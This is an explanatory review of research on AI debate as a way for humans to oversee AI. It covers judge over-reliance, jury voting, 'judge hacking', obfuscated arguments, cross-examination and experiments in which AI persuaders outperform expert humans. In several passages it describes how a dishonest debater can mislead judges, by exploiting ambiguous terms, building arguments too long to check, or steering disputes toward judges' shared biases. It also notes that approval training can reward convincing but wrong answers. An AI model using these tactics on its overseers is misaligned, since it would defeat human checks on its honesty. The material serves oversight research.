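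A bonus for accuracy made little difference in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) introduced the research in a post called *Human-AI Complementarity*, and a paper of the same name gives the full results (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hired people to check AI-written sentences for factual errors and offered some of them double pay for being at least 80% accurate. On the hardest sentences, unaided accuracy did not differ significantly, at 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it. The target may have been too high to motivate people, since someone who is right 67% of the time has only about a 6% chance of reaching 80% over 36 ratings. Pay also can't give people knowledge or skill they lack.

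An AI developer could copy the short turns and countdowns, although some scientific disputes don't fit into 600 words. But the developer can't pay judges for correct verdicts, or tell them afterwards whether they were right, on the questions debate is meant for, because nobody knows the answers. The developer could mix in some questions with known answers and reward judges for correct verdicts on those, provided the judges can't tell which ones they are. People who judge one debate for 15 minutes have little time to become tired or bored, so experiments like Carro's and Liu's can't show how well someone judges at the end of a working day.

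### Relying too much or too little on AI help

Judges may also get help from AI tools that search for evidence or point out mistakes. Judges over-rely on this help if they follow it when it is wrong, and under-rely on it if they ignore it when it is right.

| | Judge ends up right | Judge ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Justified trust in the AI | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Justified trust in oneself | Possible over-reliance |

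The bottom right cell says "possible" because some of these judges would have been wrong without any advice. To allow for this, researchers compare them with judges who had no help:

over-reliance = unaided accuracy − aided accuracy, when the advice is wrong

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, as a share of the original gap, so someone who goes from 40% to 65% after the AI says 90% has a weight of 0.5. Neither measure distinguishes good advice from bad, so a high value can mean sensible trust or gullibility. Rahman's judges, for example, often switched to the answer of a consultant who disagreed with them, whether that answer was right or wrong.

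Jain and colleagues measured how much raters relied on several forms of AI help. The raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate, and could search the web themselves. Three trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct answers. An AI assistant also searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and a tenth worked without it. Each group had about 72 people. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about, where only 60.5% of its verdicts were correct.

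| Help shown to raters | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 61% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two such outputs with opposing verdicts | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

Only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better overall than the group without help. The reasoning and verdict helped most when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong they made people about 16 points less accurate than they would have been alone (calculated from the published results). Neither the bonus for accuracy nor several warnings that the help might be misleading prevented this.

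Which form of help looks best depends on how often the assistant is right, just as accuracy in consultancy depends on the share of honest consultants. With the accuracies in the table, showing the reasoning and verdict is the better choice when the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. A developer who tested this form of help on ordinary questions would probably choose it, but raters would then be easily misled when the assistant is wrong.

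The opposing outputs in the last row amount to a debate with one turn per side and no rebuttals. Raters in this group showed no significant over-reliance, but they also didn't benefit when the assistant was right. Jain's group point out that the model had no training in arguing both sides and that raters faced twice as much text as with any other help, so they may have ignored it. Every form of help made raters slower, so they probably looked at the debates, though they may not have used the arguments in their judgments. Repeating the test with the same debates at half the length would show how much of the disappointing result came from workload.

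Other research favours showing people evidence without a conclusion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that explanations made people trust AI answers whether or not they were correct, whereas sources helped them accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the risk that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation will always defer to it. This suggests letting debate judges see each side's quotations before its argument.

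### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see any help. Doctors do this with checklists and deliberate pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, some of which were wrong.

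One group had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. A second group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, although people still followed some wrong suggestions on problems they would have solved better alone. People least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, so a developer with an ordinary workforce may see a smaller improvement.

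However, an early judgment doesn't guarantee that judges will search critically afterwards. Recchia's freelancers gave an initial probability before they read GPT-4's answers, and their research still made them more confident in the wrong answers. Asking judges to list what they would need to know, without choosing a side, might work better and would give them no early verdict to defend.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares designs for people who check AI-written plans, including the mental effort each design requires. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes remedies that make users consider the evidence themselves from those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Jain's results support the first kind, since raters who saw a verdict together with the assistant's confidence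 still relied on the assistant too much.

### When almost every answer is right

In most debate experiments, one of the two debaters is always dishonest and the judge knows it. But a person who checks the work of a good AI system will mostly see correct answers. It is hard for people who audit AI systems to stay attentive when nearly everything is fine, and AISI's agenda lists this as an open problem.

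Tired or bored judges become less sensitive, but rare errors are easy to miss even for someone who is wide awake. If a judge knows that 95% of answers are correct, it takes a very suspicious answer to make a rejection worthwhile. Suppose a judge has a *d*′ of 1.4, about the same as Michael's judges, and wants as many correct verdicts as possible. If a share *p* of the answers are wrong, the judge should raise the threshold for rejecting an answer by

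ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′

above the neutral point, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The table shows the result.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers the judge misses | Correct answers the judge rejects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 24% | 76% |
| 20% | 61% | 5% | 84% |
| 5% | 92% | 0.3% | 95% |

The judge is equally perceptive in all three cases, and accuracy rises even though the judge misses most of the errors. Real people behave similarly in simulated airport baggage screening, although they don't calculate thresholds. They miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare.

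When only 5% of answers are wrong, paying judges for each correct verdict encourages them to lean toward accepting answers. To make a judge's threshold neutral, the penalty for missing an error would have to be 19 times the penalty for rejecting a correct answer. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would then catch 38 of the 50 wrong ones instead of 4, but would also reject about 230 correct ones. Using those verdicts as rewards would often penalize a model for correct answers.

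A debate opponent can draw the judge's attention to an error. But if 95% of answers are correct and the opponent must always argue against the answer, the judge will hear about nineteen baseless objections for every valid one, and may not take the valid one seriously. Allowing the opponent to concede would make its objections more informative, provided it has an incentive to concede when the answer is right.

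Developers can also make errors less rare by adding answers they know to be wrong. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into some X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. The planted answers must resemble the system's real mistakes, or judges will learn to spot only those.

Jain's group sent people only the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI was least confident. The AI was wrong on almost 40% of these. Using the majority verdict of several people on the 280 and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the human raters had search results and quotations, though these raters had also had more practice. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Judging from the published figures, about 125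 of the AI's 236 mistakes were in the sentences it was more confident about, which people would not have checked.

Debate researchers could measure how the rarity of wrong answers affects judges by giving one group a series of debates in which half of the proposed answers are wrong and another group a series in which 5% are. Some of the same wrong answers would appear at the same points in both series, and comparing verdicts on those answers would remove any difference in difficulty. Randomising the order of the debates within each series would also let the researchers measure fatigue, by comparing judges' sensitivity in the first and last half hour. The experiment would have to be large, since 1,000 verdicts from the second group would include only 50 on wrong answers, which would give the miss rate a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

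### Choosing good judges

Irving and Askell's hope of finding "superjudges" depends on some people judging consistently better than others. A short trial is a poor way to identify them. Suppose judges' true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a candidate gets 9 out of 10 trial debates right. Over 10 debates, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the best estimate of the candidate's true accuracy is only about 75%. If they got 90 out of 100 right, the estimate would be 85%.

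Asking judges about their experience doesn't seem to identify the accurate ones either. In Liu's experiment, people with more experience of judging or taking part in debates were no more accurate. Those who said they were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those with little familiarity. This difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and may well be due to chance, since the researchers examined several kinds of experience. Still, the results don't support recruiting judges for their familiarity with detective stories and puzzles. Experience was also self-reported, and people may not describe their own skill accurately.

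Buçinca's finding suggests choosing judges who enjoy demanding mental work, though that experiment was about meals and used a single adviser. Khan's group filtered judges by their agreement with one another, which could also select people who make the same mistakes. To test any of these filters, researchers would have to let some rejected candidates judge the main debates too and compare their accuracy with that of the accepted candidates.

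### Training judges and testing whether it transfers

Practice may make judges more accurate. When Jain's group repeated their fact-checking experiment with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Many raters had gained experience in the meantime, some of it from other teams' fact-checking tasks. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned anyone to practise, and the raters who returned may have been more capable or motivated from the start.

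On the hardest sentences, the more practised raters were right 74.1% of the time without help, and search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. When they saw everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, their accuracy fell to 70.0%. An assistant that helps new judges may therefore make experienced ones less accurate, so developers would need to test it again as their judges improve.

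Evidence that instruction improves judgment is mixed. According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies of medical diagnosis found that forcing doctors to pause and think when making a decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases in advance. Everyone in Liu's study received a practice debate with feedback, so the study can't show whether this instruction helps debate judges.

To test whether feedback makes judges more accurate, and whether any gain carries over to other subjects, researchers could randomly divide judges into three groups. The first would judge biology debates and learn the right answer after each one, the second would judge the same debates without feedback, and the third would do unrelated work. All three would then judge new debates about biology and about a subject nobody had practised, such as contract law. Comparing the first two groups would separate the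 effect of feedback from that of practice. If feedback raised accuracy by eight points in biology and two in law, a quarter of the benefit would have transferred. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 independent verdicts in each group.

The final test should also include debates written by a different model. Feedback might teach judges that the honest side in the training debates tends to quote more or sound less certain. Relying on those cues would work in law as well as in biology as long as the same model wrote the debates, but it could fail in another model's debates.

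## Several judges instead of one

Instead of training better judges, a developer could give each debate to several of the judges it already has. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this helps. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right whenever two or three of them are:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, whether individual judges start above or below it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people were right about 58% of the time after reading a single debate. If each of three judges is right that often, the majority is right 62% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

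When three judges are each right 58% of the time, the whole benefit of using three instead of one comes from unanimous verdicts. All three agree in 27% of debates, and they are right in 72% of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right 58% of the time, the same as a single judge. In larger panels, too, a narrow majority is less likely to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that the majority of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, is right in 94% of cases. When the vote is 8 to 6, the majority is right in 84.5% of cases. A developer could therefore give narrow verdicts less weight in training, as long as the judges are independent.

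### When judges are wrong about the same questions

People who read the same debate see the same arguments and often share misconceptions. The table shows how this affects a majority vote. In the third column of percentages, judges are right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 36% of the time on the others, so their average accuracy is again 58%.

| Number of judges | 58% on every question | 40% on every question | 80% on half, 36% on half | Only the 36% questions |
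|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 40% | 58% | 36% |
| 3 | 62% | 35% | 60% | 30% |
| 9 | 69% | 27% | 58% | 19% |
| 101 | 95% | 2% | 50% | under 1% |

With 101 judges, the majority is right 95% of the time if all questions are equally difficult, but only 50% of the time if half of the questions mislead people. In the second case, a large enough panel is less accurate than one judge. The last column assumes that a dishonest debater learns to steer every dispute onto the misleading questions. The debater then wins 64% of the time with a single judge and almost every time with a panel of 101.

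In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among nine language models from seven companies. The models answered 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same ability. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

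The formula for the effective number of independent verdicts, used above for the detective stories, applies here too. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. With that correlation, no number of extra models could raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Giving the more accurate models more weight barely helped. The panel did beat the average model, which was right 67.5% of the time, but it was only level with the best one.

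Kohli reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for people answering the same kinds of questions, so their errors overlapped less. But the "correct" answer to each question was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so an error that most people share would have counted as correct. Those shared errors matter most in debate, and professional experience may not remove them. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trained courtroom judges showed anchoring, hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning.

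### The case for juries against judge hacking

In June 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata published *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a dispute into smaller and smaller claims, as Alice and Bob did with their prime numbers, and the judge rules only on the last one. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk. A trick that works on one judge may not work on most of a jury whose members have different weaknesses.

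How well a jury protects against a dishonest debater depends on how freely the debater can choose its claims. Suppose the debater could end the dispute on any of 100 false claims, and each judge would wrongly accept 20 of them. If the judges' weaknesses are independent, about 10 of the claims would fool a majority of three judges, and about 2 would fool a majority of nine. Nine judges would do very well on a randomly chosen claim, but a debater that picks its claims needs only one that works. With 25 independent judges, there would probably be none. If all the judges accept the same 20 claims, however, all 20 would fool a jury of any size.

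Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater can reach to be crucial. They predict that adding judges won't help when the judges share a bias. They leave it to experiments to determine whether jurors' confidence is accurate enough to be useful, how diverse a jury must be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether juries should include AI models.

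### Voting, weighting and discussion

A majority vote treats a guess and a firm conclusion alike. Weighted voting counts confident judges more. If a judge's stated confidence *c* is an accurate probability and the judges are independent, the best weight is

log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

Weighting judges by the log odds of their confidence gives a judge who is 90% sure a weight of 2.2 and a judge who is 60% sure a weight of 0.4, so the first outweighs five of the second. One badly overconfident judge can therefore overrule several careful ones.

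Judges can also discuss the debate, then either give separate final answers or be required to agree on one. Requiring agreement produces a single verdict, but a judge who has noticed a real flaw may give in just to finish.

Two well-known psychology experiments give reasons to expect something from discussion. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues had pairs of people decide which of two brief displays contained a faint target. When the two disagreed, they talked and chose an answer together. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better than their better member, but pairs with very different abilities did worse. The results fitted a simple formula,

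sensitivity of the pair = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the members' own sensitivities. Two people at 1.4 reach about 2.0 together, while someone at 1.4 paired with someone at 0.4 drops to about 1.3. The formula describes people who share how confident they are and treat both members' confidence as equally trustworthy. Debate judges could make the same mistake, since on questions without known answers nobody can tell them which of them is usually right.

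In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. According to Carro and colleagues, one minute of discussion was enough.

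Averaging several groups' guesses of a height can bring the answer closer to the truth, because one group may guess too high and another too low. Verdicts in a debate can't be averaged this way, because a judge who chooses between two statements is either right or wrong.

### Voting groups formed afterwards

Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining the answers of people who had judged debates alone. They sorted 216 people from three experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They then counted each group's votes, once with equal weights and once weighted by stated confidence.

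| Groups with the right answer | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Both increases are statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). According to the paper's abstract, weighted voting was the most accurate procedure for people, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups, and it had the same lead before anyone had read the debate.

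The 19-point increase compares groups before the debate with groups after it, so it doesn't measure the benefit of voting. Debate by itself corrected 43 of the 216 people and misled 15, a net gain of 13 points. When accuracy is near 50%, Condorcet's formula enlarges any change by about half, so 13 points become 19 or 20. Counting votes in threes therefore makes the effect of debate look larger, even if voting adds little to the final accuracy.

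Testing whether three judges are better than one requires comparing the groups with individuals who read the same debates. In Carro's three experiments, 58.6% of the 324 individuals who did so were right after the debate. Given that accuracy, Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three independent judges would be right 62.8% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed across 72 groups. But the margin of error for the groups is about 11 points, so the data are also compatible with voting having no benefit.

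The average also hides a difference between groups. In half of the groups, most members had started with the true general belief about the topic (for example, that supersonic airliners have existed), and in the other half, most had started with the false one.

| After the debate | Individuals who were right | Groups that were right |
|---|---|---|
| True general belief (for groups, most members) | 70% | 83% |
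| False general belief (for groups, most members) | 44% | 42% |

Voting seems to have helped when the majority's background belief was true but not when it was false, as one would expect if the judges shared an error. But there were only 36 groups of each kind, and the individuals in the table come from the larger pool of 324.

An advantage of forming the groups afterwards is that the voters couldn't influence each other. But the same people could have been sorted into threes in many other ways, some of which would have given a higher or lower figure than 62.5%. Averaging over many random groupings would remove this source of luck. The voting results also reuse answers already counted in the single-judge results, so they don't independently confirm that debate works. And everyone answered as the only judge, whereas someone who knows that two other people will vote might read less carefully.

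### Discussion raised confidence more than accuracy

In one of the three experiments, 127 people then discussed the debate in text chats of two to four judges. One of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator, encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. In another, 105 people each joined a chat with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements in turns of up to 50 words. The researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to humans or machines. Afterwards, each person gave their own final answer.

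| Share of people who were right | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Discussion among people changed only 13 of the 127 answers, 6 for the better and 7 for the worse. The two models corrected 9 people and misled 6, a split that could easily happen by chance. Average confidence nevertheless rose by about five points in both experiments. A developer who weights votes by confidence should therefore ask judges how confident they are before they talk to each other.

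Perhaps Carro's judges had little to tell one another. They knew little about the subject and had all just read the same 600 words. In the experiment by Navajas's group, by contrast, one person might have known the height of a nearby building and another the number of floors in the tower. The two models added arguments, but they took opposite sides, so they mostly gave people a second short debate. Carro and colleagues never required people to agree, so their experiments don't show how forced agreement affects human judges.

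They did compare uniform and diverse groups, but only with language models as judges. In panels of seven copies of the same model, discussion lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In the diverse panels this was reversed (11.1% against 27.8%). However, the judges in the diverse panels also had different demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the improvement. The researchers didn't test voting in diverse panels.

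### Separating diversity, size and voting rule

Researchers could separate these factors in people by showing each of 100 debates to 40 judges, half with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, and collecting a verdict and a confidence rating from each. They could then use a computer to assemble panels of three or seven from these 4,000 answers and count each panel's votes under both rules. In some panels, all the judges would share a belief, which would be true in half of these panels and false in the other half. The other panels would be split as evenly as an odd number allows, with each belief in the majority equally often. Both kinds of panel would then have equally accurate members on average, whereas the diverse panels of models in Carro had more accurate members than the uniform ones.

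The expected differences are small. In Carro's experiments, judges with a true belief were right 70% of the time and judges with a false belief 44%. If these rates hold and the judges' errors are otherwise independent, Condorcet's reasoning gives these majority verdicts.

| Judges in the panel | Same belief | Mixed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 61% |
| 7 | 62% | 65% |

Panels of three are very unlikely to reveal a benefit from diversity, even if there is one. With panels of seven that each judge one debate, researchers would need about 3,500 panels of each kind, or about 49,000 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reusing each answer in many computer-assembled panels requires far fewer people, but the experiment then needs many debates, because adding judges can't make up for having too few questions.

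Studying discussion requires real groups. After people give their own verdicts, researchers could randomly assign them to talk freely, talk until they agree, or reread the debate alone for the same length of time. They should then compare majority verdicts in all three conditions. Carro's figures of 62.5% for voting and 62.2% for discussion are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of groups and the second a share of people.

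Researchers should measure how often nearly every panel chooses the false answer in the same debate, as well as average accuracy, and check whether adding judges or mixing judges with different beliefs makes such debates rarer. Average accuracy alone wouldn't show how well a panel resists judge hacking. If mixed panels were three percentage points more accurate on average but still failed on the same ten debates, a debater could learn to argue like the winners of those ten.

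## Testing judges against debaters who are trying to win

Most experiments with human judges average verdicts over ordinary debates, but a debater in training keeps looking for arguments that fool its judge. Once it finds them, it may win nearly every time against judges who otherwise make few mistakes, as the conditional probability example showed.

To find out how judges cope with a debater who is trying to win, researchers have to search for arguments that fool the judges, and they can easily mistake a lucky result for an effective argument. Suppose they try 50 false arguments on ten judges each, and every argument would fool 30% of people in the long run. The most successful one will probably fool six or seven of its ten judges by chance. Researchers therefore need to test it on new judges before concluding that it exploits a real weakness.

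### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked in late 2019 for debate rules under which even a determined liar couldn't win. People debated in front of human judges, and when the dishonest side won, the team worked out why and changed the rules. If a set of rules held up, the team planned to try harder questions, bring in outside testers and offer a bounty for breaking it.

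The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They had first compared judges' accuracy with baselines, but switched to a high target because it was quicker to check and because they wanted honesty's advantage to be obvious without statistics. Their work is therefore much more useful as a catalogue of ways to win with a false answer than as a measure of how often judges go wrong.

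The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried hidden texts, but they preferred physics because judges have to deal with concepts they find confusing. They avoided questions whose answers nobody could explain, such as a problem about slinkies. Videos show what a slinky does, but the debaters couldn't find a convincing reason for it.

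Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could often dodge the question. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and raised a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer.

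The team responded by narrowing the dispute round by round. Each side backed its answer with two to four short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single objection. The judge ruled on the last, narrowest dispute. These rules made it harder for debaters to change the subject but encouraged them to exploit ambiguity, because each argument had to fit into 250 characters and short statements can often be read in more than one way.

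For example, a dishonest debater claimed that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The argument works only if "the iceberg" changes meaning halfway through.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air together | No | Yes |
| Only the ice that remains | Yes | Not necessarily |

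When the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement, the dishonest debater says it meant only the ice, but when the attack is on the claim about spilling, the dishonest debater says it meant the ice and the air together. The honest debater can explain the switch, but the explanation takes space and is hard for a layperson to follow. A judge can't simply rule against ambiguous statements, because honest debaters make them too.

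### Cross-examination

The team addressed this by letting a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. With AI debaters, the software saves a copy of the model when it makes a claim, and the honest side can later ask that copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no information about which claim the honest side is about to attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. The honest side then attacks whichever claim is false under the meaning the copy gives or, if the copy's answers vary, shows the judge the contradiction.

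The questioning takes little of the judge's attention because it happens out of the judge's sight, and a debater can ask several times and show the judge only the most useful exchange. It also changes the judge's task. The team told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful, so a judge who saw clear evidence of a lie could decide the debate without weighing everything else.

In the theoretical model, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues also found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, though they didn't measure how much it improved judges' accuracy.

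Human debaters can't be saved and copied partway through a debate, so the team devised two substitutes. In the first, each side has two members, and one of them leaves the room. When the opponent wants to cross-examine an earlier claim, the absent partner reads the debate only up to that claim and then answers. In the second, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there, which requires some good faith. The first method has the problem that honest partners can contradict each other through a misunderstanding. Researchers who test cross-examination on people should count how often this happens, since copies of one model would be less prone to it.

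Judges from an online recruitment site gave poor verdicts, partly because they didn't concentrate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a filter that accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected attentive people who would still find the debate questions hard.

### Obfuscated arguments

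Even with cross-examination, dishonest debaters could often win with what the researchers call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error but has so many steps that neither debater can find it. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Such an argument is surprisingly easy to construct. Suppose *F* is false. The liar picks a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these two steps is wrong, but nobody in the debate knows which. If *A* is true, it doesn't imply *F*, and if *A* is false, the first step fails. A slightly more elaborate version splits each step into two more, still with exactly one error in the whole argument. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

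A judge who checks 50 of these steps at random will find the error only 4.9% of the time. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be obfuscated or sound, finding no error in those 50 steps should raise their confidence that it is sound only from 50% to 51%. Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't solve the problem, because the honest side may need one too, and a dishonest opponent can claim that the honest side's argument contains a hidden error.

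Barnes and Christiano believe a debater can build arguments like this for all of the physics questions they studied. The two honest arguments they partly wrote out already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement about a single step was roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a small claim in physics, which is probably too much to ask of a layperson.

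Obfuscated arguments are a different problem from the biases that most human experiments study. Even a flawless judge would be misled by one, because nobody points out the error. Researchers can separate the two failures by showing the false step to judges who believed the dishonest side. If the judges then change their verdict, they could recognise the error but hadn't been told about it, so the honest debater or the rules need improving. If they still accept the step, the fault lies with the judges.

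It also matters whether the flaws are as hard to find as they seem. In the comments on *Debate update*, a reader asked whether other experts could find them and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. UK AISI's May 2025 research agenda still listed as an open question whether obfuscated arguments emerge in practice in AI debates.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) designed a form of debate to address this problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines it. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the error. The rewards are meant to ensure that a prover gains nothing from an argument whose error nobody can find.

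The method assumes that the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates. An argument with 1,024 independent steps, all of which must hold, violates this assumption. If each step is 99.99% likely to be true, the whole argument has a 90% chance of being sound, but at 99.9% per step the chance is only 36%. The protocol gives no answer to such unstable questions. This is safer than giving a false answer, but the protocol isn't much use if it happens often.

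AISI's 2025 agenda listed testing prover-estimator debate with people, current AI systems or both as future work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first end-to-end trial of the protocol, but the players were language models trained by reinforcement learning, so it provides no evidence about human judges. A trial with human estimators would be hard to interpret because few people can tell a 99.9% chance from a 99.99% one. It would make more sense to have models play both roles and ask people to judge the small claims at the end.

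### AI persuaders against expert humans

The OpenAI experiments used people as debaters. Models can now debate too, so researchers need to know whether a skilled human liar tests judges as severely as a model would. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models and expert humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how many points their opinions moved compared with those of a control group that chatted about something neutral.

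| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | 13.9 |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them received coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. No human persuader's estimated persuasiveness was higher than the AI's average.

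A judge who can resist being fooled by a human liar may therefore still be fooled by a model. Hiring better debaters or training them longer is unlikely to solve this problem, because these debaters were already about as good as people get.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of such claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

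Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. If the same is true of debate judges, a dishonest debater can safely fill a long turn with false claims unless the opponent exposes them.

Word limits could remove much of this advantage. Carro's debaters had 100 words per turn and Khan's had up to 150 per round, far fewer than the unrestricted AI used but two to three times as many as the restricted AI used. The OpenAI experiments show that a very tight limit is risky because it leaves no room to define terms. Researchers could run the same AI debates with limits of 50, 150 and 300 words to find which limit best helps judges tell true answers from false ones.

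Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in political opinion, not whether people found the right answer, and nobody argued for the other side. An opponent might cancel out most of the AI's advantage, especially if it were another AI that could reply just as fast. The results are a good reason to use AI debaters in experiments with human judges, but they can't show that people would judge an AI debate badly.

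### Approval without correctness

Hackenburg's models were instructed to persuade but weren't trained on the participants' reactions. Training on human approval could make a model more convincing without making it more truthful. Kenton's group cite early evidence of this from Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training with human feedback encouraged convincing but factually wrong answers.

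Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern when a model judge rewarded their solver without hearing a critic. To measure how well the judge coped, they used the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If *H* is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

correlation = (*H* − *F*) × √{*p*(1 − *p*)/[*q*(1 − *q*)]}

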